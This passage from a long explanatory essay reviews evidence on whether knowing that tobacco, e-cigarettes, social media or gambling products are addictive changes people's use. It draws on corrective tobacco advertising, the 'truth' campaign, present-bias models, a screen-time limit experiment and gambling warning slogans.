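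Any critic of Viscusi's account has to explain two large trials that support it. If people already know the risks, more information should not reduce smoking. The Hutchinson project gave students over 45 hours of lessons across several school years, including material on addiction and on short-term and long-term harm, and found no difference in smoking between them and other students. COMMIT, a community program that included information about health risks, had virtually no effect on heavy smokers. Viscusi concluded that there was no gap in knowledge left to fill. But the result would be the same if students learned something new about addiction and did not act on it, or if knowing a fact about cigarettes did not change their plans for themselves. The trials are strong evidence against relying on lessons about addiction, but they do not show that the students who went on to smoke had made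 an informed choice.

### E-cigarettes and the problem of direction

E-cigarettes are a useful test because teenagers in the 2010s encountered them before their addictiveness was common knowledge. *Harm and Addiction Perceptions of the JUUL E-Cigarette Among Adolescents* found that 35.3% of adolescents thought they would be very likely to become addicted if they used a JUUL, a popular brand, and 7.3% thought it very unlikely. Current users chose "very unlikely" more often than those who had never tried one (11.1% versus 6.2%). *The Role of Knowledge and Risk Beliefs in Adolescent E-Cigarette Use*, a pilot study of 69 adolescents, found that vaping was strongly associated with beliefs about the risk of addiction but not with general knowledge of the risks. *Psychosocial Correlates of Exclusive and Dual Nicotine Use among Adolescents* found that those who considered e-cigarettes very or extremely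 addictive were less than half as likely to use them, relative to using nothing, as those who saw little or no danger of addiction.

This is uncertain support for telling teenagers about addiction as well as disease, because vaping may itself change what they believe. A teenager who already vapes has a motive to believe that he won't get hooked, and he may also have learned from experience that he is, or that so far he isn't. A meta-analysis, *Association between Harmful and Addictive Perceptions of E-Cigarettes and E-Cigarette Use*, found that young people who had tried e-cigarettes were more likely than others to rate them less addictive than tobacco cigarettes, and also more likely to rate them more addictive. The National Academies' *Ending the Tobacco Problem* (2007) had described similar contradictions in research on smoking, where some studies found that adolescents who had smoked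 saw more risk than those who hadn't and others found that they saw less. If use changes beliefs in both directions, we cannot tell how beliefs affected use by comparing users with non-users.

Few of the young Chinese raters mentioned earlier ranked the addiction message as the most effective, and people in a 2026 Stanford study of social media labels also gave a warning about addiction low ratings. The word "addictive" may be too familiar, or it may suggest a product that people enjoy.

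### The cigarette companies' forced statements

American courts created something close to a national test of whether learning that a company made its product addictive on purpose helps people. The Justice Department sued the tobacco companies in 1999, and in 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler ordered them to publish corrective statements on five topics: the health effects of smoking, secondhand smoke, addictiveness, the false promise of "light" cigarettes, and the design of cigarettes to deliver more nicotine. In the statement on design, the companies had to tell the public that they had designed cigarettes with enough nicotine to create and sustain addiction.

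The companies fought the order and its wording for eleven years. Common Dreams' *Cigarettes and Sinners* (2011) quotes one of the confessions the Justice Department proposed: "We told Congress under oath that we believed nicotine is not addictive." A later version opened with a federal court's ruling that the companies had "deliberately deceived the American public". On appeal, the companies persuaded the courts to remove that admission from the introduction. The statements ran in newspapers from November 2017 to May 2018 and on television for a year, then appeared on company websites and on leaflets attached to cigarette packs.

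*Exposure to Court-Ordered Tobacco Industry Antismoking Advertisements Among US Adults* (Chido-Amajuoyi, Yu and colleagues, 2019) reports that only 40.6% of adults and about half of smokers surveyed in early 2018 recalled seeing the court-ordered statements. Among adults under 35, the age group most likely to start smoking, the figure was 37.4%. The Tips From Former Smokers campaign, by comparison, had reached almost 80% of smokers in three months.

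In *Association of Exposure to Court-Ordered Tobacco Industry Antismoking Advertisements*, Chido-Amajuoyi, Agaku and colleagues (2020) examined whether smokers who had seen the statements were more likely to intend to quit. They analyzed a second survey, from early 2019, using the answers of 610 current smokers, two thirds of whom had seen at least one statement. Of those who had seen none, 53.0% were seriously considering quitting within six months, compared with 55.6% of those who had seen one type of statement and 65.8% of those who had seen several types. After the researchers adjusted for age, income, education and other characteristics, the odds of intending to quit were 2.19 times as high for people who had seen several types as for people who had seen none (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 4.34). Odds are the number who intend to quit divided by the number who don't, so they rise faster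 than the share who intend to quit.

Rates of actual quit attempts did not clearly differ. In the past year, 60.0% of those who had seen several statements had stopped for at least a day in an attempt to quit, compared with 56.7% of those who had seen none (adjusted odds ratio 1.31, interval 0.69 to 2.52).

The survey cannot show that the statements led smokers to plan to quit without leading them to try, because it was cross-sectional, with each respondent answering only once. Smokers who are already thinking about quitting probably pay more attention to statements about smoking and remember them better, so the intention could have come first. Adjusting for income and education does not rule this out. The order is even less clear for quit attempts. Respondents reported attempts and statements over the same twelve months, so someone might have tried to quit in May and first seen a statement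 in December.

The result for attempts is also too imprecise to show that the advertisements failed. Its interval includes both a reduction in the odds of almost a third and an increase larger than the one for intentions. Chido-Amajuoyi and colleagues concluded that the advertisements had not been effective in prompting attempts, which is stronger than their data allow. Their estimate for each further type of statement seen was more precise and showed no change in the odds of an attempt (1.00, interval 0.84 to 1.20). That makes a large benefit from seeing more types of statement look unlikely, though the problem of timing remains.

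The survey is an even weaker test of the effect of knowing the designer's intent. It grouped all five topics together, so a smoker who had seen the statements on lung disease and secondhand smoke counted as having seen several, even if he had read nothing about nicotine. In the earlier survey, fewer people reported seeing the statement about nicotine design than any other. Those who did see it may not have been very surprised. In a national survey published in 2002, fifteen years before the companies' admission, 92.7% of people disbelieved the industry's claim that it did not manipulate nicotine levels. Viscusi described that survey in his testimony for Philip Morris USA.

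### Showing teenagers how they are manipulated

The best evidence that knowing a company's intent can protect people comes from the "truth" campaign, which treated that knowledge as a reason to rebel. The campaign began in Florida in 1998 and went national in 2000, with money from the settlement between the states and the tobacco companies. Earlier advertisements had mostly told teenagers that smoking was bad for them, while this campaign showed them executives who had lied and marketers who wanted them as customers. In one famous advertisement, young people piled body bags outside a tobacco company's headquarters to show how many people tobacco kills each day.

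Farrelly and colleagues (2005) estimated the national campaign's effect by comparing areas where its advertisements ran more often with areas where they ran less often. Smoking among students in grades 8, 10 and 12 fell from 25.3% to 18.0% between 1999 and 2002, and they attributed about 22% of the fall to the campaign, which is 1.6 percentage points, or roughly 300,000 fewer young smokers. In a later study that followed individual adolescents through 2004, Farrelly and colleagues (2009) estimated that the campaign had kept about 450,000 young people across the country from starting to smoke.

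Most of the decline therefore had other causes, and cigarette prices had risen sharply after the settlement. Cities weren't randomly assigned to the campaign, so places with more advertising could have differed in ways the researchers didn't measure. But more exposure was associated with less smoking, as one would expect if the advertisements worked, and the researchers measured smoking itself rather than ratings of the messages. A comparison with Philip Morris's own youth campaign, "Think. Don't Smoke", is also suggestive. Teenagers who had seen its advertisements were more open to smoking than those who hadn't, whereas exposure to the truth campaign was associated with stronger attitudes against tobacco.

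Truth also featured deaths, humor and a style that teenagers liked, so its success can't be credited to the exposure of manipulation alone. In a 2016 experiment on junk food, the psychologists Christopher Bryan, David Yeager and colleagues came closer to isolating that message. They randomly assigned 536 eighth graders to different reading material. Some read an exposé of how food companies engineer junk food to be addictive and market it to young children. It presented healthy eating as a way to take a stand. Others read ordinary health education or something unrelated to food. The next day, in a seemingly unrelated setting, the students who had read the exposé were more likely to choose healthier snacks and drinks over sugary ones.

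A choice made one day later could easily reflect a passing mood, so in a second experiment, published in 2019, Bryan, Yeager and Hinojosa tracked what eighth graders bought in the school cafeteria for about three months. The students also altered food advertisements, graffiti style, to make them honest. Boys who got the exposé bought 31% less unhealthy food and drink per day than boys who got traditional health education, and the difference lasted to the end of the study. Both boys and girls came to feel less positively about junk food advertising, but girls' purchases did not differ between the two lessons.

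A three-month change in real purchases is an unusually good result for a classroom exercise, and it suggests that information about a company's intent can change behavior. The result calls for caution because the study found no difference among girls and measured only cafeteria purchases, so boys who skipped the cookies there could have bought some elsewhere. Besides informing teenagers, who dislike being controlled by adults, the lesson gave them a way to see refusing as an act of independence. A standard warning from an adult may provoke reactance instead.

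It is less clear whether this approach works on people who are already dependent. Most of the teenagers in the truth audience did not smoke, and the campaign's best-supported effect was on starting. Some eighth graders may find junk food hard to resist, but skipping a soda does not cause nicotine withdrawal. The smokers in the corrective-statement survey were adults, many of them over 50, and resentment of the company was presumably no longer enough to make them quit. The statements seem to have accomplished so little, which might be because of dependence or because the companies delivered the news themselves, in flat legal prose, to an audience that had long suspected it. Chido-Amajuoyi and colleagues suggest adding admissions of deception and personal stories from former smokers. A trial that showed truth-style advertisements to long-term smokers and counted how many quit would distinguish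 between these explanations better than another survey of recall.

Social media falls between the two cases. Most teenagers already use it, but many have a habit that is weaker than nicotine dependence. An exposé might work on them as it did on the boys in the cafeteria, but the effect would have to last night after night, with an app that their friends also use.

### Calling oneself addicted

Some people who come to believe that a product is addictive will decide that they are addicted to it. That could be useful self-knowledge, or it could persuade them that trying to stop is pointless. Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood studied this among Instagram users in 2025. According to Nature Asia's *Instagram users overestimate social media addiction* (2025), 18% of the 380 American adults in their first sample at least somewhat agreed that they were addicted to Instagram, and 5% agreed strongly. Only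 2% had symptoms that put them at risk of addiction, such as cravings, withdrawal and continued use despite harm. Anderson and Wood suspect that the news encourages users to overestimate their addiction. In three years of American coverage, they found 4,383 articles that used the phrase "social media addiction" and 50 that used "social media habit".

They then ran an experiment with 824 other users, described in Science Media Centre Spain's *Adults who use Instagram a lot overestimate its “addictive” nature* (2025). One group reflected on their addiction to Instagram before answering questions about control and blame, while the other group only answered the questions. Those who had thought of their use as an addiction felt less in control of it and blamed both themselves and Instagram more for their overuse.

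The gap between 18% and 2% may be smaller than it looks. Natalia Martín-María, a psychologist who commented on the research for Science Media Centre Spain, noted that the participants were 44 years old on average and that younger people use these apps most. Esther Rincón, another commentator, pointed out that without agreed diagnostic criteria, researchers must rely on questionnaires to decide who is addicted. In everyday speech, "I'm addicted" often just means "I use this more than I'd like", which was true of far more than 2% of the people in Allcott and colleagues' experiment. Some young people seem to use the word carefully. In *Abusive Practices, Self-regulation Strategies, and the Language of Addiction*, an interview study in southeastern Spain, only those whom the researchers classed as at medium or high risk applied it to themselves.

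The effect on felt control matters because someone who thinks she can't stop has less reason to try. A 20-year-old student quoted in *Exploring the psychological dynamics of intensive smartphone use among university students* said of her own addiction, "I know I am, but I kind of pretend I'm not." Admitting it had evidently not helped her much. But a person who trusts her willpower less might put her phone in another room, which would probably work better than resolving again to use it less. Anderson and Wood's experiment doesn't show which of these happens more often, because it measured how people felt right after thinking about addiction, not how long they spent on Instagram that week.

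## Why people who know the danger keep using

A person can know that a product is harmful, addictive and designed that way, and still use it every day. She may have decided that the benefits outweigh the harm. She may resolve to stop each day but repeatedly give in. The sight of her phone may make her crave something she no longer much enjoys, or she may stay on a platform because everyone she knows uses it. Researchers have developed a theory from each of these explanations, and the theories differ on what effect more information would have. A new fact about harm should matter a good deal to someone who is weighing harms against benefits, but much less to someone who can't carry out her own plans or can't leave without losing touch with her friends.

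### Users who think it is worth it

Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, argued that even strong addictions are usually rational, in the sense that addicts look ahead and follow a consistent plan. In their model, past use builds up a stock that fades over time. For a harmful product, a larger stock makes the person worse off but also makes the next dose more attractive. A product is addictive for someone if using more now leads them to use more later.

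Before lighting up, a rational smoker considers the full price of a cigarette, which is what he pays at the shop plus the value of the future health, earnings and enjoyment he gives up by smoking it. Suppose a cigarette costs 50 cents and he thinks it will do another 50 cents' worth of damage. If he learns that the damage is $1.50, the full price rises from $1 to $2, and he should cut down as he would if the government had added a dollar of tax.

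The theory also accounts for behavior that looks irrational. Because smoking now and smoking later reinforce each other, a strongly addicted person can't easily settle at a few cigarettes a day, so the theory predicts that if he quits, he will quit abruptly. Becker and Murphy see failed attempts as experiments by someone looking for a less painful way to quit. They compare a smoker who says he wants to quit but can't to a single person who says she wants to marry but can't. In their view, each will do it once the long-term benefits outweigh the short-term loss. They accept that addicts are often unhappy, since a divorce or a tour of duty in Vietnam can start an addiction that outlasts it. But they think such people would be even unhappier if somebody stopped them from using.

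As evidence, they cited the response to health news about smoking. Ippolito, Murphy and Sant had estimated that the news lowered cigarette consumption per person by 34% within eleven years of the 1964 Surgeon General's report. Smoking among men aged 21 to 24 fell by more than a third between 1964 and 1975, although most of the harm to them was decades away. Much else changed in those years, so the information probably caused only part of the decline.

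Gruber and Köszegi, in *Is Addiction “Rational”?*, devised a cleaner test of whether smokers look ahead. If smoking today makes a person want to smoke more next month, then someone who learns that cigarette prices will soon rise should cut down right away. State legislatures often pass a cigarette tax increase a month or more before it takes effect. American birth certificates record how much mothers smoke, which gave the economists roughly four million observations a year. The women smoked less after a tax increase had passed but before prices rose. The estimate is not very precise, and women who have just been pregnant may think about the future more than other smokers do. Still, it suggests that news about the future can change how much people dependent on nicotine smoke today.

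The theory has the most trouble, though, explaining why some addicts want their choices restricted, since a rational addict would not. Gruber and Köszegi distinguish quitting aids, which make abstaining less unpleasant, from self-control devices, which only make using less pleasant. A rational smoker might well chew nicotine gum, but he would have no reason to join a cessation program they describe, in which smokers tore up a dollar bill for every cigarette beyond their daily limit. If he thought the extra cigarette was worth having, he would smoke it and keep the dollar. The philosopher Jon Elster similarly objects that the theory doesn't fit many addicts' ambivalence or their wish for more self-control.

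A failed warning is harder to use as evidence against the theory, because Becker and Murphy allow people to care as little about the future as they like. Someone who heard that cigarettes would kill him at sixty and kept smoking could still count as rational. Chaloupka (1990), in *Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking*, found that younger and less educated smokers behaved much more shortsightedly than others. On this theory, a warning about lung cancer would affect them least, even if they believed it. Better tests are whether users want limits on themselves and whether they can predict their own behavior.

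### Plans that give way in the moment

The woman with the video app, who said at lunch that she meant to cut down, was still watching at midnight. A consistent planner might do that if she had learned something new in the afternoon, but she hadn't. Economists explain such reversals with present bias, the extra weight that people give to whatever happens now. O’Donoghue and Rabin (2002), in *Addiction and Present-Biased Preferences*, write a person's view of her own future like this:

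value today = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

Here u₀ measures how good or bad the present moment is, and u₁, u₂ and so on measure the moments after it. δ stands for ordinary impatience, which grows steadily with delay. β (beta) shrinks the weight of every later moment by the same proportion. Someone with a β of 1 has no present bias, but if her β is lower, her preference depends on when she is asked.

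Suppose an hour of videos at eleven at night gives the woman 10 units of pleasure and costs her 15 units of tiredness the next day. Her β is 0.6, and δ is 1 to keep the arithmetic simple. At lunch, both the pleasure and the cost are in the future, so β shrinks both:

0.6 × 10 − 0.6 × 15 = −3

She would rather not watch. At eleven, the pleasure is immediate and β shrinks only the cost:

10 − 0.6 × 15 = 10 − 9 = +1

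She watches. She was sincere at lunch, and she has neither forgotten the cost nor changed her mind about its size.

Suppose she had thought the cost was 12, and a warning convinced her that it was 15. Even though she applies the warning to herself, it raises the cost she feels at eleven o'clock only from 7.2 to 9, which is still less than 10, so she watches anyway. The warning would change what she does only if it convinced her that the cost was above 10 ÷ 0.6, or about 16.7.

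The same warning would work on people with a β between 0.67 and 0.83, who keep using the phone when the harm is set at 12 but put it down when it is set at 15. People with a higher β put it down even without the warning. Those with the strongest present bias, who are likely to be among the heaviest users, carry on as before. This would fit the modest effects of pictures on cigarette packs.

The example depends on the value of β. Gruber and Köszegi take 0.6 from the economist David Laibson, but they think 0.7 or more is plausible over the few weeks or months that matter most for smoking. At 0.7, a harm of 15 would feel like 10.5, and the woman would go to bed. So present bias makes warnings less effective than the size of the harm would suggest, but not useless.

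#### What people believe about their own self-control

People can also be wrong about their own β. O'Donoghue and Rabin call someone naive if she believes her β is 1 and sophisticated if she knows its true value. Many people are probably in between. Suppose the woman believes her β is 0.8. At lunch, she expects tonight's cost to feel like 0.8 × 15 = 12, which is more than 10, so she predicts she will abstain. A blocker that shut the app at eleven would keep her to her plan, but she sees no need for one. If she knew her β was 0.6, she would expect to give in and would be willing to pay for the blocker.

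In this example, the warning made matters worse. Before it, she thought the harm was 12 and expected it to feel like 9.6 at eleven o'clock. That is less than 10, so she expected to give in, and because she would rather not, she had a reason to install the blocker. After the warning she expects to resist, so she no longer has that reason. The numbers are invented, and a slightly stronger warning would have stopped her. But the same thing could happen to real people, since learning about a danger can raise their confidence that they will avoid it by more than it raises their chances of doing so.

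Smokers' behavior is consistent with naivete. According to figures Gruber and Köszegi cite, 38 million of the 46 million American smokers in 1993 had tried to stop, and the average smoker tried once every eight and a half months. More than half of serious attempts failed within a week. A rational smoker might keep trying in the hope of getting lucky, but the economists doubt that people would take so long to learn how hard quitting is. Among high school seniors who smoked more than a pack a day, those who expected to quit were no more likely to do so. Five years later, 74% of those who had said they would not be smoking were smoking, compared with 72% of those who had said they would be.

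Naivete also makes it easy to put off quitting. A naive smoker may agree that quitting is well worth the misery but think next week would be a better time. When next week comes, he thinks the same. He always believes he is about to quit, so he has no reason to dispute a leaflet on the benefits of quitting.

O'Donoghue and Rabin show that people aren't always safer for knowing their own weakness. This knowledge has two opposing effects on someone deciding whether to use an addictive product today. If she expects to use it tomorrow whatever she does, abstaining today achieves less, so she may as well give in. They call this the pessimism effect. But if abstaining today would make her less hooked and so more likely to resist tomorrow, she has an extra reason to abstain, which they call the incentive effect. When temptation stays constant throughout life, their model implies that people who know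 their weakness are more likely to become addicted than people who don't, because they may see addiction as inevitable. They are also more likely to quit once addicted.

Temptation is probably strongest in youth, so a sophisticated teenager who expects to outgrow the attraction of cigarettes has no reason to think he is doomed to smoke. A naive one may start smoking during those years and never get around to quitting. O'Donoghue and Rabin conclude that in realistic conditions, present bias leads to severely harmful addictions only when people are at least partly unaware of it. The same reasoning suggests that calling herself addicted would lead a person to install a blocker if she thinks something she does today will make tomorrow easier, and to give up if she thinks nothing will.

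Gruber and Köszegi doubt that the market would supply enough self-control aids to people who know they need them. If one firm developed an injection that made smoking painful, another would profit by selling a drug that temporarily relieved the pain. Gruber and Köszegi argue for taxes instead, and calculate that even modest present bias would justify a cigarette tax at least a dollar a pack higher than the rational theory would. Smokers pay a tax immediately, so present bias doesn't lead them to discount it as they would a warning about lung cancer.

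### Wanting without liking

The woman in the example above at least enjoys the videos, but some people keep using a product they no longer enjoy much. The psychologists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge argued in 1993 that this can happen because the brain handles the drive to get something ("wanting") partly separately from the pleasure of having it ("liking"). Dopamine matters much more for wanting than for liking. When someone repeatedly takes a drug, the sights, places and moods that go with it can acquire "incentive salience", meaning that they attract attention and set off a craving. With further use, the craving can grow while the pleasure stays the same or fades.

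Much of the evidence comes from rats, which lick their lips at sweet tastes in a way that researchers can score as a sign of pleasure. After Berridge and Robinson destroyed almost all of the dopamine in rats' brains, the rats stopped seeking food but reacted to sugar on the tongue as before. In another experiment, Cindy Wyvell and Berridge taught rats to press a lever for sugar and, separately, to associate a signal with free sugar. When the rats later received the signal with no sugar available, they pressed the lever in a burst, and a small dose of amphetamine in a dopamine-rich part of the brain made the burst much larger. The amphetamine didn't make the rats like sugar more. There is suggestive evidence in people too. Some patients who take dopamine-boosting drugs for Parkinson's disease begin to gamble compulsively, and the urge often fades when their doctors reduce the dose.

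If this theory is right, even knowing that they won't enjoy a product may not protect users. Suppose the videos now give the woman only 5 units of pleasure. At eleven o'clock, the next day's harm still feels like 9 units, so she should go to bed. But a notification lights up her screen and sets off a craving, which adds another 5 units to the pull of the app. She opens it, gets 5 units of pleasure, and suffers 15 units of harm the next day. To stop her, a warning would again have to raise the harm she expects above 16.7 units, whereas leaving the phone in the kitchen would remove the craving without changing her beliefs or requiring her to resist it.

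The theory would also explain why smokers in the San Diego trial whose packs carried pictures enjoyed their cigarettes less but did not cut down more than the other smokers. A warning may reduce the pleasure of smoking without reducing the craving, though the trial was not designed to test this.

Robinson and Berridge developed their theory for drugs, which act directly on the brain's dopamine system. Notifications and unpredictable rewards make a similar effect plausible for social media, but the comparison is much less well established. Craving is also hard to distinguish from present bias by behavior alone, since both can lead a person to do at night what she decided against at lunch. The clearest difference between the theories is that putting the phone out of sight should weaken a cue-driven craving but leave present bias about as strong.

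### Staying because everyone else does

The reasons discussed so far are psychological, but people also keep using products because others do. A student with perfect self-control who knows exactly what Instagram does to her evenings might stay on it because her friends make plans there. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) defines a product market trap as a product that people feel pressure to use because others use it, even though they would prefer that it didn't exist.

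They tested for such traps with more than 1,000 American college students. First they asked how much the students would need to be paid to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else stayed. Then they asked how much the students would need if the other participants at their university had also been offered money to deactivate. Finally, they asked what students would pay, or would need to be paid, for all participating students at their university, themselves included, to deactivate together. The researchers drew some offers at random and carried them out if a student's answers implied acceptance, so the answers could have real consequences. They told students that the joint deactivation would happen only if two thirds of the university signed up.

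| Average for current users, four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed to quit when others are also offered money to quit | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone to quit | $24 | $6 |

The average TikTok user would be $24 better off if nobody on campus used the app, but $55 worse off if she alone left it. She is therefore right to stay while everyone else does, even though she would pay to get rid of the app. In all, 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would pay something to have everybody leave. Students who didn't use the apps wanted this even more, presumably because they were left out without getting any of the entertainment.

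Judging by these prices, a warning would have to convince the average TikTok user of roughly another $55 worth of harm every four weeks to persuade her to leave on her own. But if the same warning persuaded many students at once, the price of leaving would fall for each of them. Information might therefore do more when a group receives it and can act on it together. Wait Until 8th, a pledge for American parents, works this way. Parents promise not to give their children smartphones before the end of eighth grade, but the pledge takes effect only when at least ten families in the same grade at the same school have signed.

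The exact amounts warrant caution. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2024), the full account of the experiment, Bursztyn and his coauthors report that only 57% of those who began the TikTok survey, and 46% of those who began the Instagram one, agreed to take part in a deactivation study. Those who agreed may have been unusually tired of social media. Students also put the chance that the joint Instagram deactivation would happen at only about 45%, although those who thought it more likely gave even more negative valuations. Only 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer to live in a world without the app, far fewer than the 60% who would pay for a shared month off. Some of the 60% may simply want a break that doesn't cut them off from anyone.

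General dislike of technology companies doesn't seem to explain the results. When the researchers repeated the exercise with map apps, which people use without caring much who else does, users valued having them around, and only 5% wanted a world without them.

Social pressure doesn't explain everything. Donaldson (2026), in *How do social media platforms trap users in networks they would rather leave?*, describes research from UNSW Business School in Australia as showing that people stay because leaving is worse, not because they are addicted. Bursztyn and colleagues asked users who wished the apps gone why they still used them. Fear of missing out was the main reason for 76% of the Instagram users but only 40% of the TikTok users, and others mentioned entertainment, information or addiction. People may keep watching a feed of strangers' videos for different reasons than they keep using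 an app full of classmates. Slot machines create little of this social pressure, since few people play them to keep up with their friends.

### A test with 2,000 phone users

The 2020 experiment by Allcott and colleagues offers the most direct evidence on how well people understand their own use and whether they want help limiting it. The researchers recruited participants through Facebook and Instagram advertisements that didn't say the study was about social media use. Participants installed an app on their Android phones that recorded screen time from the spring to late July. The study focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which participants used for a combined average of 153 minutes a day at the start. Its measure of social media use therefore includes ordinary web browsing but leaves out TikTok.

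#### Paying people to use less

A randomly chosen quarter of the participants could earn $50 for each hour they cut from their average daily use over three weeks, up to $150. This amounted to $2.50 for every hour they stayed off the apps. They cut their use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. They still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the comparison group in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. The reduction outlasted the payments, which suggests that social media use is habit-forming, so that using less now makes it easier to use less later.

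Before the payments began, participants predicted that they would cut their app use by an average of 52 minutes a day, which was almost exactly right. They later predicted that part of the reduction would last. But they didn't act on what they knew. The researchers had told them about the payments three weeks in advance, and a rational addict would have started cutting down at once to weaken the habit before the payments began. The researchers' model puts that early reduction at about 16 minutes a day. In the second half of the wait, participants used the apps about 2 minutes a day less, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

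This is one of the clearest cases in which awareness did not change behavior. People described the habit accurately in a survey, then used their phones as if it didn't exist. The result is hard to reconcile with Becker and Murphy's theory and differs from what Gruber and Köszegi found among mothers who smoked. Perhaps a tax increase makes people think about quitting for good, while a three-week bonus for reducing screen time gives them less reason to prepare.

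#### Letting people set their own limits

The researchers also gave a randomly chosen 60% of participants a tool for setting a daily time limit on each app. Changes took effect the next day, so nobody could raise a limit on impulse. When time ran out, the app closed, and most people either had to wait to extend it or couldn't extend it at all. Of those given the tool, 89% set a limit, and in the last three weeks of the study 78% still had one low enough to restrict their usual use.

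Access to the tool reduced use of the six apps by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks, and the effect was still 19 minutes a day in the final week. About half of the time saved went to other apps on the phone. Participants were willing to give up an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks. A rational addict has no self-control problem and a completely naive one doesn't think he has one, so neither should want such a tool. Most participants therefore seem to have had a self-control problem and been at least partly aware of it.

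People who had neither the payments nor the tool repeatedly underestimated their future use of the apps, by about 6 minutes a day, or 4%. That error is small, but it may well be larger among people who guess without looking at a log. The researchers had just reminded these participants how much they had used the apps in the previous three weeks, and paid some of them up to $5 for an accurate forecast.

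After cutting down, both groups reported fewer signs of addiction, such as losing sleep or using the phone longer than they intended. Those who received payments also scored slightly higher on a measure of well-being, mostly because they could concentrate better. Neither the payments nor the limits had a clear effect on happiness, anxiety or depression.

### Where the 31% comes from

Allcott and colleagues attribute 31% of social media use to self-control problems. They estimated this share with a model that combines the two parts of their study, rather than observing a 31% reduction from the time limits. The model includes a term for temptation, which raises the apparent value of using an app in the moment but not when a person plans ahead. This term could represent present bias or a craving set off by a cue.

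The calculation starts with the payments. An incentive of $2.50 an hour reduced daily use by 56 minutes, or 0.93 hours, so it would take $2.50 ÷ 0.93, or about $2.68 an hour, to reduce use by one hour a day. The limits reduced use by 24.3 minutes a day, or 0.405 hours, in their first three weeks. If the limits worked by removing temptation, then temptation must be as strong as a payment of

$2.68 × 0.405 = $1.09 an hour

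The same method can measure naivete in money. An error of 6.13 minutes a day corresponds to about 27 cents an hour, so participants underestimated their temptation by roughly a quarter. The woman in the earlier example, who thought her β was 0.8 when it was 0.6, underestimated her present bias by half, so she was much more naive than these volunteers.

The last step is to account for habit. Someone who gives in to temptation today wants to use the app more tomorrow, and giving in again then adds to that higher level of use. The researchers estimated from how the effect of the payments faded that an extra minute a day over three weeks adds about a third of a minute a day over the next three. Over time, these effects accumulate and roughly double the impact of temptation, from 24 minutes to 48, which is 31% of the 153 minutes.

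About half of the estimate thus comes from an effect the researchers measured, and the other half from an assumption about how habits accumulate. The assumption is the weaker half. If the model were right, the effect of the limits should have grown over the twelve weeks as people's habits weakened, but it shrank slightly. Allcott and his coauthors acknowledge this and suggest that people may have become less motivated to stick to their limits, or that habits may respond differently to limits than to payments.

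The figure also rests on the assumption that the limits removed all temptation and did nothing else. If some temptation remained, because people extended their limits or switched to a laptop, 31% is too low. It is too high if some participants set strict limits because they thought the researchers wanted them to. Carrera and other economists have shown that people sometimes sign up for commitment devices for similar reasons, or out of confusion. Allcott and colleagues reply that their participants kept the limits for weeks, and that those who most wanted to reduce their screen time set the tightest limits. This is a reasonable answer, though the surveys guided people through setting limits that matched their stated ideal. At the start of the study, only 23% were moderately or very interested in limiting their apps, and only 5% already used a tool to do so.

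The participants volunteered during the first months of the pandemic and were younger, more educated and more often female than American adults overall. Adjusting for such differences raises the estimate, as do most of the alternative assumptions the researchers tried. They also left out users' influence on one another. In a 2026 policy brief, they note that one person's overuse may draw in friends, whose habits then grow, so self-control problems and collective traps could make each other worse.

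The estimate treats the limit a person chooses in advance as what she really wants, and anything beyond it as a mistake. Someone might answer that the woman at eleven o'clock knows how much she needs to unwind, and that she underrated this need at lunch. Many people pay for limits and keep them, which supports the estimate's assumption but doesn't settle the question for people who never wanted limits. The estimated loss is also modest. By the researchers' own simplified calculation, overuse costs the average user $4.62 every three weeks, or 22 cents a day, and people can overuse social media and still get a lot out of it.

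Participants' forecasts of their own use may matter more than the 31% to anyone designing a warning. Most participants wanted to use less and accepted help when someone offered it, so telling them that social media is addictive would have added little. But they underestimated how much they would use it in the future. The woman who believes her β is 0.8 would gain more from learning that it is 0.6 than from another fact about sleep, as long as she then installed the blocker. In their brief, Allcott and colleagues suggest that lessons in digital literacy could help people to predict their use more accurately and teach them which tools work. They cite a forthcoming study by Joshi, Kaur and Song in which a digital wellness program reduced the signs of addiction that college students reported.

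## Warnings during play: gambling messages

A gambling site can show a warning in the middle of a session, so the gambler doesn't have to remember what she resolved hours earlier. The site also records every bet, so it can show her exactly how much she has lost. If knowledge fails to protect people mainly because they don't have it in mind when the urge comes, or because they underestimate their own use, gambling messages should work better than most warnings.

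### How machines and apps hold players

The anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll spent years studying slot machine players and designers in Las Vegas. In *Addiction by Design* (2012), she describes regular players who now play mainly to stay in "the zone", a trance-like state in which they forget time, money and worries, rather than to win. Designers help keep them there by removing pauses. They replaced levers with buttons and coins with credits, so a practiced player can start a new game every few seconds.

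Machines also make losses feel less like losses. In a near miss, the reels stop with a jackpot symbol just above or below the winning line, and designers can make this happen more often than it would by chance. Machines also present some losses as wins. If a player stakes $1 across many lines and gets 30 cents back, the machine plays the lights and music of a win, although the player has lost 70 cents.

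Phones removed more obstacles to gambling. The Danish Competition and Consumer Authority's *Do Behaviorally Informed Pop-Up Messages Curb Problematic Gambling Behavior?* (2023) notes that people can now gamble anywhere at any hour, move money easily and receive a personalized experience. A message on a gambling site has to compete for attention with everything else on the screen.

### Slogans

In 2014, amid public concern about gambling advertising, a group of large British operators began putting the slogan "When the fun stops, stop" on their advertisements, shops and websites, according to *Sludge, dark patterns and dark nudges*, a taxonomy of deceptive design in online gambling.

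*Impact of the "when the fun stops, stop" gambling message* (Newall, Weiss-Cohen and colleagues, 2022) tested the slogan in three online experiments with British gamblers. Participants received money to bet with and kept whatever they didn't bet. In the first experiment, 506 people accepted or refused a series of bets on real football matches. Those who saw the slogan accepted 41.3% of the bets, compared with 37.8% for those who didn't. In the second, 1,500 people could play online roulette, and those who saw a yellow version of the slogan bet about 3.6% more of their available money than those who saw none. A black-and-white version made no clear difference, and neither did the slogan in the third experiment, in which about 1,000 people bet on football.

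The evidence that the slogan increases gambling is weak, since even the roulette result is just compatible with no effect. There is stronger evidence against a useful benefit, because the first experiment's confidence interval for the odds of accepting a bet runs from 7% lower with the slogan to 61% higher.

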